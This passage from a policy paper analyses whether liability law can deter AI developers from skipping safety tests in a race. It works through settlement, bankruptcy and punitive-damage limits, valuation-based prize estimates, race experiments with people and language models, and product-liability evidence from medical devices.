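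Many AI harms may be closer to the tobacco cases. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil doubts that liability can deal with harms that follow from a long series of causes, and says nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems that interfered with an election.

Claimants who are unsure of winning settle for less. In Bartz, the law allowed damages of up to $150,000 per book, or $72 billion for the 482,460 books in the case. The authors settled for about $3,000 a book, 2% of the maximum but four times the usual minimum. The judge noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing. The pirated collections held millions of titles, but the settlement also left out books that their owners had not registered with the Copyright Office in time.

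Delayed payment reduces the cost further. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, with the last $450 million not due until September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic*, reported that authors would receive nothing before the end of 2026 and that any appeal could delay their money further. Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

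For larger bills, the timing of payments can matter more than the total. Suppose the tobacco companies had owed their $206 billion in 25 equal yearly payments and could earn 10% a year on money they had not yet paid. Setting aside about $75 billion at the start would have covered the whole bill.

These reductions multiply. Suppose an AI disaster does $300 billion of harm, and claimants can prove that the developer caused $200 billion of it. They settle for half of that, paid in ten equal yearly instalments. At 10% interest, the developer needs to set aside only $61 billion, about a fifth of the harm.

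Bankruptcy can reduce payments further. When Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, went bankrupt in 2019, American states claimed that it owed them more than $2 trillion. In November 2025 a judge approved a plan worth $7.4 billion, or about a third of a cent per dollar claimed. Most of the money came from the family that owned the company.

Insurance preserves a developer's incentive to be careful only if the premium rises with the risk. AI developers may also find little coverage at any price. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for Bartz. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that other insurers appear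 to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. A developer would therefore have to pay most of a large award from its own assets.

### Limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages could make up for these reductions, but the US Supreme Court restricted them in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a driver it insured, Curtis Campbell, who then faced a judgment far above his policy limit. Campbell and his wife sued, and the Utah Supreme Court upheld $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

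The US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of 145 times the compensatory damages violated due process. It wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, an equal sum in punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows. On reconsideration, the Utah court reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

A 9-to-1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages gives a damages multiplier of 10, and a 1-to-1 ratio gives a multiplier of 2. Compensation for an AI disaster would certainly be substantial, so the limit is more likely to be 2. Baumann and Heine's patent race required a multiplier of 41 in the earlier example. Punitive damages for a near miss could require an even higher multiplier, unless courts counted the harm that might have happened.

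Large punitive awards have rarely survived appeal. In 1994, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The Supreme Court cut the sum to $507.5 million in 2008, limiting punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages under maritime law. A Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in 2000, and higher courts threw out the entire award.

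### What valuations imply about the prize

The $1.75 trillion figure comes from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which reported that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the same close. Both used the same share price, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion and 13 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that the shares were trading 45% above the offer price by December 4. On the larger share count, that made Anthropic worth about $2.2 trillion.

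OpenAI reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, but that includes its rocket and satellite businesses. Google DeepMind has no market value of its own because it belongs to Alphabet.

None of these figures measures the prize itself. A company's market value includes its cash and the profits it would earn in second place, and it changes with investors' mood. Anthropic's value fell by $260 billion, more than the whole tobacco settlement, between late morning and the close of its first day of trading. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about who would win the race in those hours to explain the fall.

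Market value is closer to an average of what the company would be worth in first and second place. If F is its value after finishing first, S its value after finishing second, and w its chance of finishing first, then

**Market value = w × F + (1 − w) × S**

and the prize, V, is F − S. The table applies this to a company worth $1.75 trillion.

| Value of second place, as a share of first | Prize if the company has a 50% chance of winning | Prize if it has a 25% chance |
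|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.18 trillion | $0.19 trillion |
| 70% | $0.62 trillion | $0.68 trillion |
| 50% | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Nothing | $3.5 trillion | $7 trillion |

The prize can be a tenth of the market value or several times as large. The odds of winning make little difference unless second place is worth almost nothing.

OpenAI, today's runner-up, was valued in November at 71% of Anthropic's first-day value. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports its third-quarter revenue as $10 billion, which is 60% of Anthropic's. These ratios suggest a prize of roughly $600 billion to $1 trillion. But OpenAI's valuation includes its chance of overtaking Anthropic, so it probably overstates what second place would be worth once the race was over.

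Anthropic's leaders seem to expect a wider gap between damage awards and the value of leading. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. Its founders hold a special share that largely leaves them in control, so the prize they expect may affect the company's decisions more than the prize investors expect.

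A reasonable range for V is $200 billion to $1.4 trillion if the runner-up remains a strong business, and $3.5 trillion or more if it does not.

### The award needed to change a decision

Suppose a developer is considering one more month of tests, and the prize is $1 trillion. The delay would lower its chance of finishing first by 2 percentage points, which is close to what Gan's odds imply for two evenly matched labs. Waiting therefore costs $20 billion. The tests would also lower the chance of a disaster by 1 point, and claims succeed half the time. Skipping the tests then adds half a cent to expected liability for every dollar of the award, so the award that balances the two sides is

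**$20 billion ÷ (1% × 50%) = $4 trillion**

This amount is 19 times the 1998 tobacco settlement and more than twice Anthropic's first-day value. An AI disaster could do that much harm, but the developer could not pay for it. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that an AI system might help spread a worse virus.

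A bill the size of the one for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill would add only $325 million to expected liability. If leading is worth $20 billion a month, avoiding that added liability would justify about 12 hours of delay.

The next table changes one input at a time. It shows where the developer would start running the tests if the award were as large as the tobacco settlement, or if claimants could take the full value of a $1.75 trillion company.

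| Input | Starting value | Developer runs the tests with a $206 billion award if the input is... | Developer runs the tests with a $1.75 trillion award if the input is... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $1 trillion | Below $52 billion | Below $438 billion |
| Chance of winning lost by waiting | 2 points | Below 0.1 points | Below 0.9 points |
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 1 point | Above 19 points | Above 2.3 points |
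| Chance that a claim succeeds | 50% | Not even at 100% | Not even at 100% |

A higher chance of claims succeeding in court would not be enough on its own. Even if every claim succeeded, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of losing $1.75 trillion would change the expected loss by only $17.5 billion.

Smaller changes to several inputs can have the same effect as a large change to one. If the prize is $200 billion and a month of tests lowers the chance of winning it by half a percentage point, waiting costs $1 billion and the necessary award falls to $200 billion. If the prize is $3.5 trillion and the other inputs keep their starting values, the necessary award is $14 trillion. The 50% success rate may also be optimistic. If the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, as in the example of the $300 billion disaster, the harm must reach $10 trillion to offset a $1 trillion prize.

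Frequent, moderate harms are easier to deter than rare catastrophes. The developer will run the tests if they prevent more than $40 billion of expected harm, half of which it would have to pay for. A 1% chance of a $4 trillion catastrophe and 20 cyberattacks that each do $2 billion of damage both amount to $40 billion, but the developer can pay only for the attacks. A series of similar attacks may also make causation easier to prove. If the prize were $200 billion, preventing four such attacks would be enough to make the tests worthwhile, or two if courts doubled the damages.

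Skipping the tests would have to expose the developer to about 13 extra settlements the size of the one in Bartz to match the $20 billion cost of waiting.

Weil expects liability to discourage projects whose risks exceed their benefits. It may fail to do so in a race, because the developer's gain can be much larger than society's. Suppose a month of testing would reduce the expected harm from a possible $1 trillion disaster by $10 billion, and the delay would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. The tests are worth running, but the developer would skip them, because skipping them would gain it $20 billion, mostly at its rival's expense, and raise its expected liability by only $5 billion. Weil acknowledges that winner-take-all races may distort the market in ways that liability does not correct.

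### The prize as collateral

A developer with a large valuation also has more to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI could now survive the $20 billion liability that Trout expected to bankrupt some start-ups, and either could pay for a disaster as costly as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's account, and then raised another $81 billion. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion.

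Claimants can also collect from a company's future profits by becoming shareholders. PG&E, a California utility whose equipment started deadly wildfires, left bankruptcy in 2020 after agreeing to pay victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. A developer that won the race could pay the same way if courts could still enforce judgments against it.

This possibility matters most for a poor challenger. A developer with $1 billion of assets loses only that amount if its system causes a disaster during the race. If the disaster happens after the developer has won and is worth $2 trillion, claimants can seize far more. With the starting values, skipping the tests adds $5 million to the developer's expected liability in the first case and $10 billion in the second. A developer that seems judgment-proof today therefore has some reason to worry about harm its system might cause after it wins.

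More collateral does not necessarily make a developer more careful, though, because the temptation to race grows with it. In the example, the developer will run the tests only if claimants can collect at least four times the prize. If they can take everything the winner owns, the winner must be worth at least four times the prize, so second place must be worth at least three-quarters as much as first. When second place is worth nothing, the prize is the winner's entire value, and seizing all of it provides only a quarter of the deterrence needed.

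If the prize and the winner's worth grow in proportion, the developer's decision stays the same. Suppose the winner is worth $2 trillion and the prize is $500 billion, and skipping the tests gains the developer $10 billion while adding at most $10 billion to its expected liability. If the prize and the winner's worth both double, the gain and the maximum added liability each rise to $20 billion.

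But damages also depend on the harm, so once a developer can pay in full, a higher valuation increases its gain from skipping the tests but not its expected liability. If the disaster does $2 trillion of damage, a developer worth $4 trillion owes the same $2 trillion in compensation as one worth $2 trillion. Skipping the tests still adds $10 billion to its expected liability, but its gain from skipping them is twice as large.

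The collateral may also lose value just when claimants need it. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. AI developers also have large commitments to other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at about $800 billion, and Deutscher puts OpenAI's for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. These are mostly payments for future services, and if a developer went bankrupt, its suppliers could resell some of the capacity. But they could still claim part of its remaining assets. If victims and suppliers were each owed $300 billion and ranked equally in bankruptcy, they would split $200 billion of assets evenly, and victims would recover a third of their losses.

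A higher valuation helps most with precautions that require money but cause no delay. If the $1 million test in the earlier example did not slow development, a developer with more than $1 billion to lose would run it regardless of the size of the prize.

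## Experiments and simulations of races with penalties

The break-even awards in the last section assume that developers exactly weigh gains against expected losses. Experiments can show how people behave when a shortcut might win them a prize or make them lose everything they have earned.

### People racing for a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race; 340 participants completed the experiment. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more immediately. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 units and the Safe player earns 0.6. If both choose Unsafe, each earns 2 units, compared with 1 each if both choose Safe.

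The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who is further ahead at the end receives 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. Only winners risk a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

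| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, from the second round on | Average earnings over nine rounds if both players always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 units |
| 60% | 56% | 27 units |
| 90% | 56% | 7 units |

Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. At the higher risks, both would do much better by choosing Safe, but people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for gambling would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its players took significantly more risk than those in the other two groups.

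The rules may explain why the harsher penalty made so little difference. Suppose two players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, except that one chooses Unsafe once. That player wins the whole prize instead of half, and has only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. Choosing Unsafe once raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99.

Players' choices depended more on the rival's behaviour than on the level of risk. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

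Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one statistical model, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). The association was not significant in a model that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113), and it was reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

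### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its sequences matched none of the common patterns.

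The best predictor of a player's next move also varied. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

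It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of questions asking for an expected payoff. A model that cannot calculate its expected payoff cannot weigh a penalty against a prize, so these results are weak evidence of how AI systems would respond to liability.

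Pham and colleagues also report that human winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This reflects the selection effect. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who choose them more often are more likely to win, even though only winners can suffer a setback.

### How far the setback resembles a lawsuit

In this game, players bear the risk of their own shortcuts. The setback works like a lawsuit that always succeeds and takes everything the winner earned. The experiment therefore suggests that even guaranteed enforcement may not stop shortcuts when one shortcut can decide the race.

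The game cannot show how people respond to uncertain enforcement, because it has only one probability. A maximum risk of 60% could represent a 60% chance of an accident for which the winner always pays, or a 90% chance of an accident after which two-thirds of claims succeed.

The size of the penalty is also unrealistic. A penalized winner loses the prize, so a larger prize brings a larger penalty. Real damages depend on the harm and may be tiny compared with the value of leading. All players in the game can also lose everything they earned, so none is judgment-proof in the way a poor developer is.

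Finally, a setback hurts only the player who has it. Players who would risk their own £2 might be more careful with a stranger's money, or less careful if the stranger bore the whole loss.

### Races in which strategies spread by imitation

Evolutionary models do not assume that developers calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that race each other in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those that earn more. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, but may lose everything in a disaster. The human experiment builds on this model.

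When the prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, two thresholds determine the outcome. If all developers are unsafe, they finish races s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, where p is the chance of disaster. One threshold is therefore s × (1 − p) = 1, below which developers as a group are better off if everyone is safe.

Safety can leave developers better off as a group and still fail to spread. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. If unsafe developers are s times as fast and lose their winnings with probability p, safety therefore spreads by itself only when 3 × s × (1 − p) is below 1. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, p must be above 78%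 for safety to spread by itself, but only above 33% for developers to earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe.

| Chance of disaster from unsafe development | Better for developers as a group | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of penalties for unsafe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Reduce the group's earnings |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Can help |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

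Adding more developers to each race widens the middle zone, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Penalties do more harm than good in the low-risk zone, but only because the model leaves out everyone's losses except the developers'. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses equal to the value of the prize, the 33% threshold would fall to 17%. If those losses were ten times the value of the prize, it would fall to 3%. The case against penalties at low risk is therefore weak when disasters harm outsiders, which is the kind of harm liability law addresses.

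In each round of the model, others may find out that a developer is unsafe, and the developer then earns nothing for that round. This penalty doesn't change either threshold in a short race, because one round's profit is tiny compared with the prize. Anthropic's settlement in Bartz, equal to about eight days of its revenue, is a penalty of roughly this kind.

If the penalty were instead losing the prize, safe development would spread once courts imposed it on enough of the unsafe winners that avoided a disaster. The threshold is about 56% if the chance of disaster is 50% and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

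In a long race, where profits along the way matter more than the final prize, the risk of being found out deters unsafe development. A perpetual AI race in which each lead brings only a few months of extra profit would be closer to this case, so moderate but frequent penalties might be enough.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival by giving up some of their own speed. This penalty is more like a court order to stop work than an award of damages. It can help even if the safe developer loses as much speed as the rival does. If the safe developer can bring both itself and the rival to a halt, safe behaviour spreads throughout the middle zone. In the low-risk zone, a penalty that slows the rival a lot and the safe developer only a little suppresses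 development that would have benefited the group. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem, but they usually reduce unsafe development less. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is and penalties when the danger is clearly high.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can choose whether to be subject to penalties. They may sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only signatories that break it face sanctions. This arrangement produces good outcomes for society in every short race the paper considers. The White House Accord has no sanctions for signatories that break it.

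These models usually assume that every developer is equally likely to race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead gave a few developers many rivals and most developers only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, which reduced the need for regulation. Frontier AI is probably closer to the original assumption, since its few leading developers all compete with each other. The simulations also may not predict the behaviour of such a small group well, because simulated developers learn by imitating each other over many races, while a frontier developer may get only one chance at a decisive lead.

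### Laboratory tests of liability rules

Other experiments have tested liability directly, though without a race. For *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) ran six sessions in a laboratory in Jena, Germany, each with 30 students in the main task. Each student could pay 1 unit to lower the chance of an accident in that round from 5% to 1%. If an accident happened, another student, who could do nothing to prevent it, lost all their money.

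| Rule | Share of decisions in which students paid for safety |
|---|---|
| No liability | 52% |
| Strict liability | 67% |
| Negligence | 71% |

Liability increased care by 15 to 19 percentage points, with no statistically significant difference between strict liability and negligence. Students paid for safety half the time even when they faced no liability. A purely selfish person would never have paid without liability, and would nearly always have paid under either rule. Concern for others may explain why students paid without liability. A taste for risk partly explains why they didn't pay more often under liability, since students who described themselves as risk-lovers paid less often.

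Under strict liability, students acting as injurers paid for safety 69% of the time when they could cover the victim's loss and 65% when they could not, a difference that was not significant. But the insolvency was mild. Injurers always had at least 35 units to lose, and the precaution was worth buying for anyone with more than 25. The experiment therefore did not test the case of a developer that could pay only a small fraction of the harm.

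Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, tested more severe insolvency with 240 participants in Strasbourg. Pairs of players acted as firms that jointly caused pollution. Each could invest between 0 and 23 units, which reduced the damage from a maximum of 500. The best outcome for society required each firm to invest 13. These are the averages over 20 rounds when each firm owed half the damage, up to the limit of its assets:

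| Assets of the two firms | Richer firm's investment | Poorer firm's investment | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 | 12.6 | 7.8 | 78 |
| 120 and 20 | 15.5 | 0.9 | 108 |
| 80 and 20 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 394 |

Investment in care fell sharply when neither firm could pay its share, and by the last round firms in the poorest pairs were investing almost nothing. This agrees with Shavell's prediction that strict liability has no effect on parties with few enough assets.

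The experiments also tested different precautions. Students in Jena made an accident less likely, while those in Strasbourg made the damage smaller. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest showed that a firm gains nothing from reducing the damage if it will go bankrupt anyway.

A rich firm facing a poor one invested more than the social optimum to make up for the poor firm's neglect. In an AI race, the same response could backfire, because a rich developer's extra tests would not make a poor rival's system safer and might help the rival win.

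Garcia and colleagues also tested joint and several liability, under which the richer firm pays whatever the poorer one cannot. The Future of Life Institute's bill contains a similar rule. When the firms had assets of 120 and 20, joint and several liability raised the poorer firm's investment from 0.9 to 3.1 and barely changed the richer firm's. Damage was not significantly lower, and society was slightly worse off after including the cost of the extra investment.

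Liability may also affect behaviour when the expected payment is too small to deter anyone. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, let participants choose actions that benefited them but could harm strangers, under either strong or weak enforcement. They found that liability rules strengthened people's concern for others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. A developer's staff might respond the same way, although none of these participants risked losing a race by being careful.

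### A race with victims and limited assets

None of these experiments combines a race for a prize, victims outside the race, and damages capped at what the injurer owns. The AI race experiment has the prize but no victims, and the Jena experiment has victims and capped damages but no race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding liability to their game in future work.

Such an experiment could keep the Safe and Unsafe moves but have an accident take money from a third participant. The winner would keep the prize and pay damages out of a starting balance, which might be £10 for one player and £1 for the other. Researchers could compare races in which neither player is liable, both can pay in full, or only one can. The change in each player's Unsafe choices would measure the care effect, and the change in who wins would measure the selection effect. A further version could let victims collect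 damages from the prize as well, to test whether a poor player becomes more careful when winning would give it something to lose.

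## Product liability and research spending in other industries

American manufacturers have faced lawsuits over dangerous products for decades, so economists can measure how those suits affect research. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective products cause. Most studies measure spending on research and development (R&D), patents or the number of new products. All three are indirect signs of how much care a firm takes over safety. A patent may cover a safer design or a cheaper one, and a firm that launches fewer products may be testing them for longer or abandoning some of them.

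### Liability costs across American manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, studied large American manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. They measured liability by the cost of liability insurance as a share of sales and compared it with R&D spending. Higher liability costs were associated with more R&D when those costs were low or moderate, but with less R&D when they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised R&D as a share of sales by 15%.

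A firm can reduce its liability by researching safer product designs. But once damages and insurance premiums take most of the profit, the firm may do better to drop the product, which would also end the research.

To find the turning point, Viscusi and Moore fitted a curve instead of a straight line. A simple curve of this kind is

**R&D share = a + b × C − d × C²**

where C is liability costs as a percentage of sales and the data determine a, b and d. R&D peaks where C = b ÷ 2d. With invented values of 2, 1.2 and 0.3, the peak comes at 2% of sales:

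| Liability costs, % of sales | R&D, % of sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 |

A firm with liability costs of 3% would do more research if those costs fell slightly, but it still does more than it would with no liability. On this curve, liability reduces research below the no-liability level only when costs exceed twice the turning point, the level at which research peaks. Viscusi and Moore placed ten industry groups at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

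The curve is symmetrical by construction, so the predicted fall at very high costs depends partly on the formula. Research may also attract lawsuits, instead of lawsuits encouraging research. Viscusi and Moore found in earlier work that industries with many patents had higher liability costs relative to sales, perhaps because courts are harder on novel products. Viscusi (2012) accepts in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that causality is hard to sort out. However, liability costs were more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. This favours the view that lawsuits encourage research, since suits over defective designs concern the product.

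The dissertation *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction* used industry-level data and reported the opposite result, that greater producer liability lowered both R&D spending and the number of new products.

### Malpractice reforms and device patents

Changes in the law provide better evidence of cause than comparisons between firms do. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied one such change in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017). Between 1985 and 2005, a number of American states capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses, so doctors had less to fear from malpractice suits. Galasso and Luo matched medical instrument patents to the states where the inventors lived and found that patenting was about 14% lower where a cap was in force. The caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, so a general decline in invention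 is an unlikely explanation.

The doctors faced the suits, and the inventors responded to what doctors wanted to buy. In Galasso and Luo's theory, the threat of a suit makes doctors avoid risky new devices but also buy safer ones to protect themselves. The second effect should be larger in specialties where suits are common. As predicted, the fall in patents was much greater in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics than in dentistry and optics, where it was small and statistically insignificant.

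Liability therefore increased innovation here, and probably directed it towards lower-risk devices. Patients may have gained less than the patent counts suggest, because some of those devices could protect doctors from suits while doing little for patients. For AI, the study supports making customers liable as well as developers. A hospital that must pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to pay more for a safer system. Its developer could then earn money from caution, offsetting part of what it loses by moving more slowly.

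### Suppliers that left the implant market

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, examined a case with the opposite result. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek's polymer. Silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits after a leading maker of breast implants also went bankrupt. Implants brought these suppliers little revenue compared with the damages they might owe, and a growing number stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

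Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of the other devices. It also fell at American firms relative to foreign firms, which could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. A drop in patients' demand would have hurt both American and foreign firms, so the loss of materials is the more likely cause.

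In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the benefit of any accidents avoided.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on it are start-ups that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim. A frontier developer that sells its model to small medical companies could, like DuPont, refuse to supply them and carry on racing. This is plausible because Galasso and Luo found no fall in polymer patents, even at DuPont. Liability of this kind would remove some useful and some dangerous applications without slowing work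 on more capable models.

A frontier developer could also be in Vitek's position if the companies that rent it computing power feared being sued. Those companies would lose much more by withdrawing than DuPont did, because frontier developers are among their largest customers.

### Lawsuits against device makers

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024; final version 2026), Galasso and Luo studied medical device makers that patients had sued directly. They followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of these firms faced mass litigation, in which one federal court handles many similar suits together. Plaintiffs filed about 215,000 cases against those 16 firms, and the median litigation lasted about seven years.

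In years without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device in a product category where it had faced suits at some point. During litigation, the chance was about 40% lower, or roughly 22%.

| Outcome in the affected product category | During litigation | After litigation |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's new products | Down about 40% | Back to normal from about the second year |
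| Other firms' new products | Down about half as much | |
| Defendant's safety-related patents | Up | Back to the earlier level |
| Reported accidents with newly introduced devices | Down | Down further |

Defendants did not launch fewer products in other categories or patent less overall. Liability therefore shifted their research towards safety but delayed the products that might have used that research.

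A dangerous device could cause both the suits and the fall in new products, so Galasso and Luo looked for reasons other than danger why some devices attracted fewer suits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million accident reports in a database that the public could not see. Accident reports made litigation more likely only when they were public. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) also barred many state-law suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Suits over those devices then fell relative to suits over other high-risk devices. Both comparisons confirmed that litigation reduced new products and gave a larger effect than the 40% estimate.

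The evidence on safety is less certain. Devices introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported accidents, and a smaller share of those accidents involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of the drop in accidents. They also identified safety patents by searching for words such as "reliable" and "failure", which is a rough method.

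New product launches recovered only when litigation ended, however long it had lasted, so part of the delay seems unrelated to the time needed to make a device safer. Lawyers advise defendants to think carefully before redesigning a product, because plaintiffs may present the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer might hesitate to release a safety fix during a lawsuit for the same reason.

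In a race, the defendant's delay relative to its rivals' matters most. Suppose two firms each have a 37% chance of launching a product in a year, and litigation lowers the defendant's chance to 22% and the other firm's to 30%. The defendant's expected share of their launches then falls from 50% to 42%. This selection effect need not favour the more dangerous firm. Firms with more public accident reports were more likely to face suits, so litigation may have slowed makers of the riskier devices. But as the hidden reports show, a developer that publishes its accidents could attract suits while an equally dangerous rival that conceals them avoids them.

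The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois require incident reports, which could therefore affect liability for AI. Victims who can see these reports can sue more easily, but that also gives developers a reason to report less.

### Radiation scares and safer scanners

Fear of an accident can redirect research even when the law stays the same. In late 2009, newspapers reported that CT scanners had exposed patients to excessive radiation. Galasso and Luo, in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents and FDA clearances for radiation devices with those for other devices before and after the reports. Manufacturers developed more technology to reduce radiation risk and introduced more new products, and no supplier had to leave the market.

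Buyers had become more worried about radiation, so manufacturers could profit by reducing it. Galasso and Luo attribute the change to this worry, so the change is evidence about liability only to the extent that lawsuits also alarm customers. Regulators responded at the same time. Galasso and Luo (2020) show in an appendix that the FDA began taking much longer to approve radiation devices than comparable ones. Slower approval would tend to reduce the number of new products, so it cannot easily explain the rise, but stricter review might account for some of the turn towards safety.

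### Vaccines, contraceptives and small aircraft

A few industries had liability costs near the high end of Viscusi and Moore's curve. In an encyclopaedia article on liability, Viscusi gives the example of the Copper-7 contraceptive device. Its maker, G. D. Searle, spent $1.5 million in one year defending four suits. It won them all but withdrew the product, which had annual sales of only $11 million.

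Vaccine makers faced much larger claims. In the early 1980s, parents began to blame the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), suits rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

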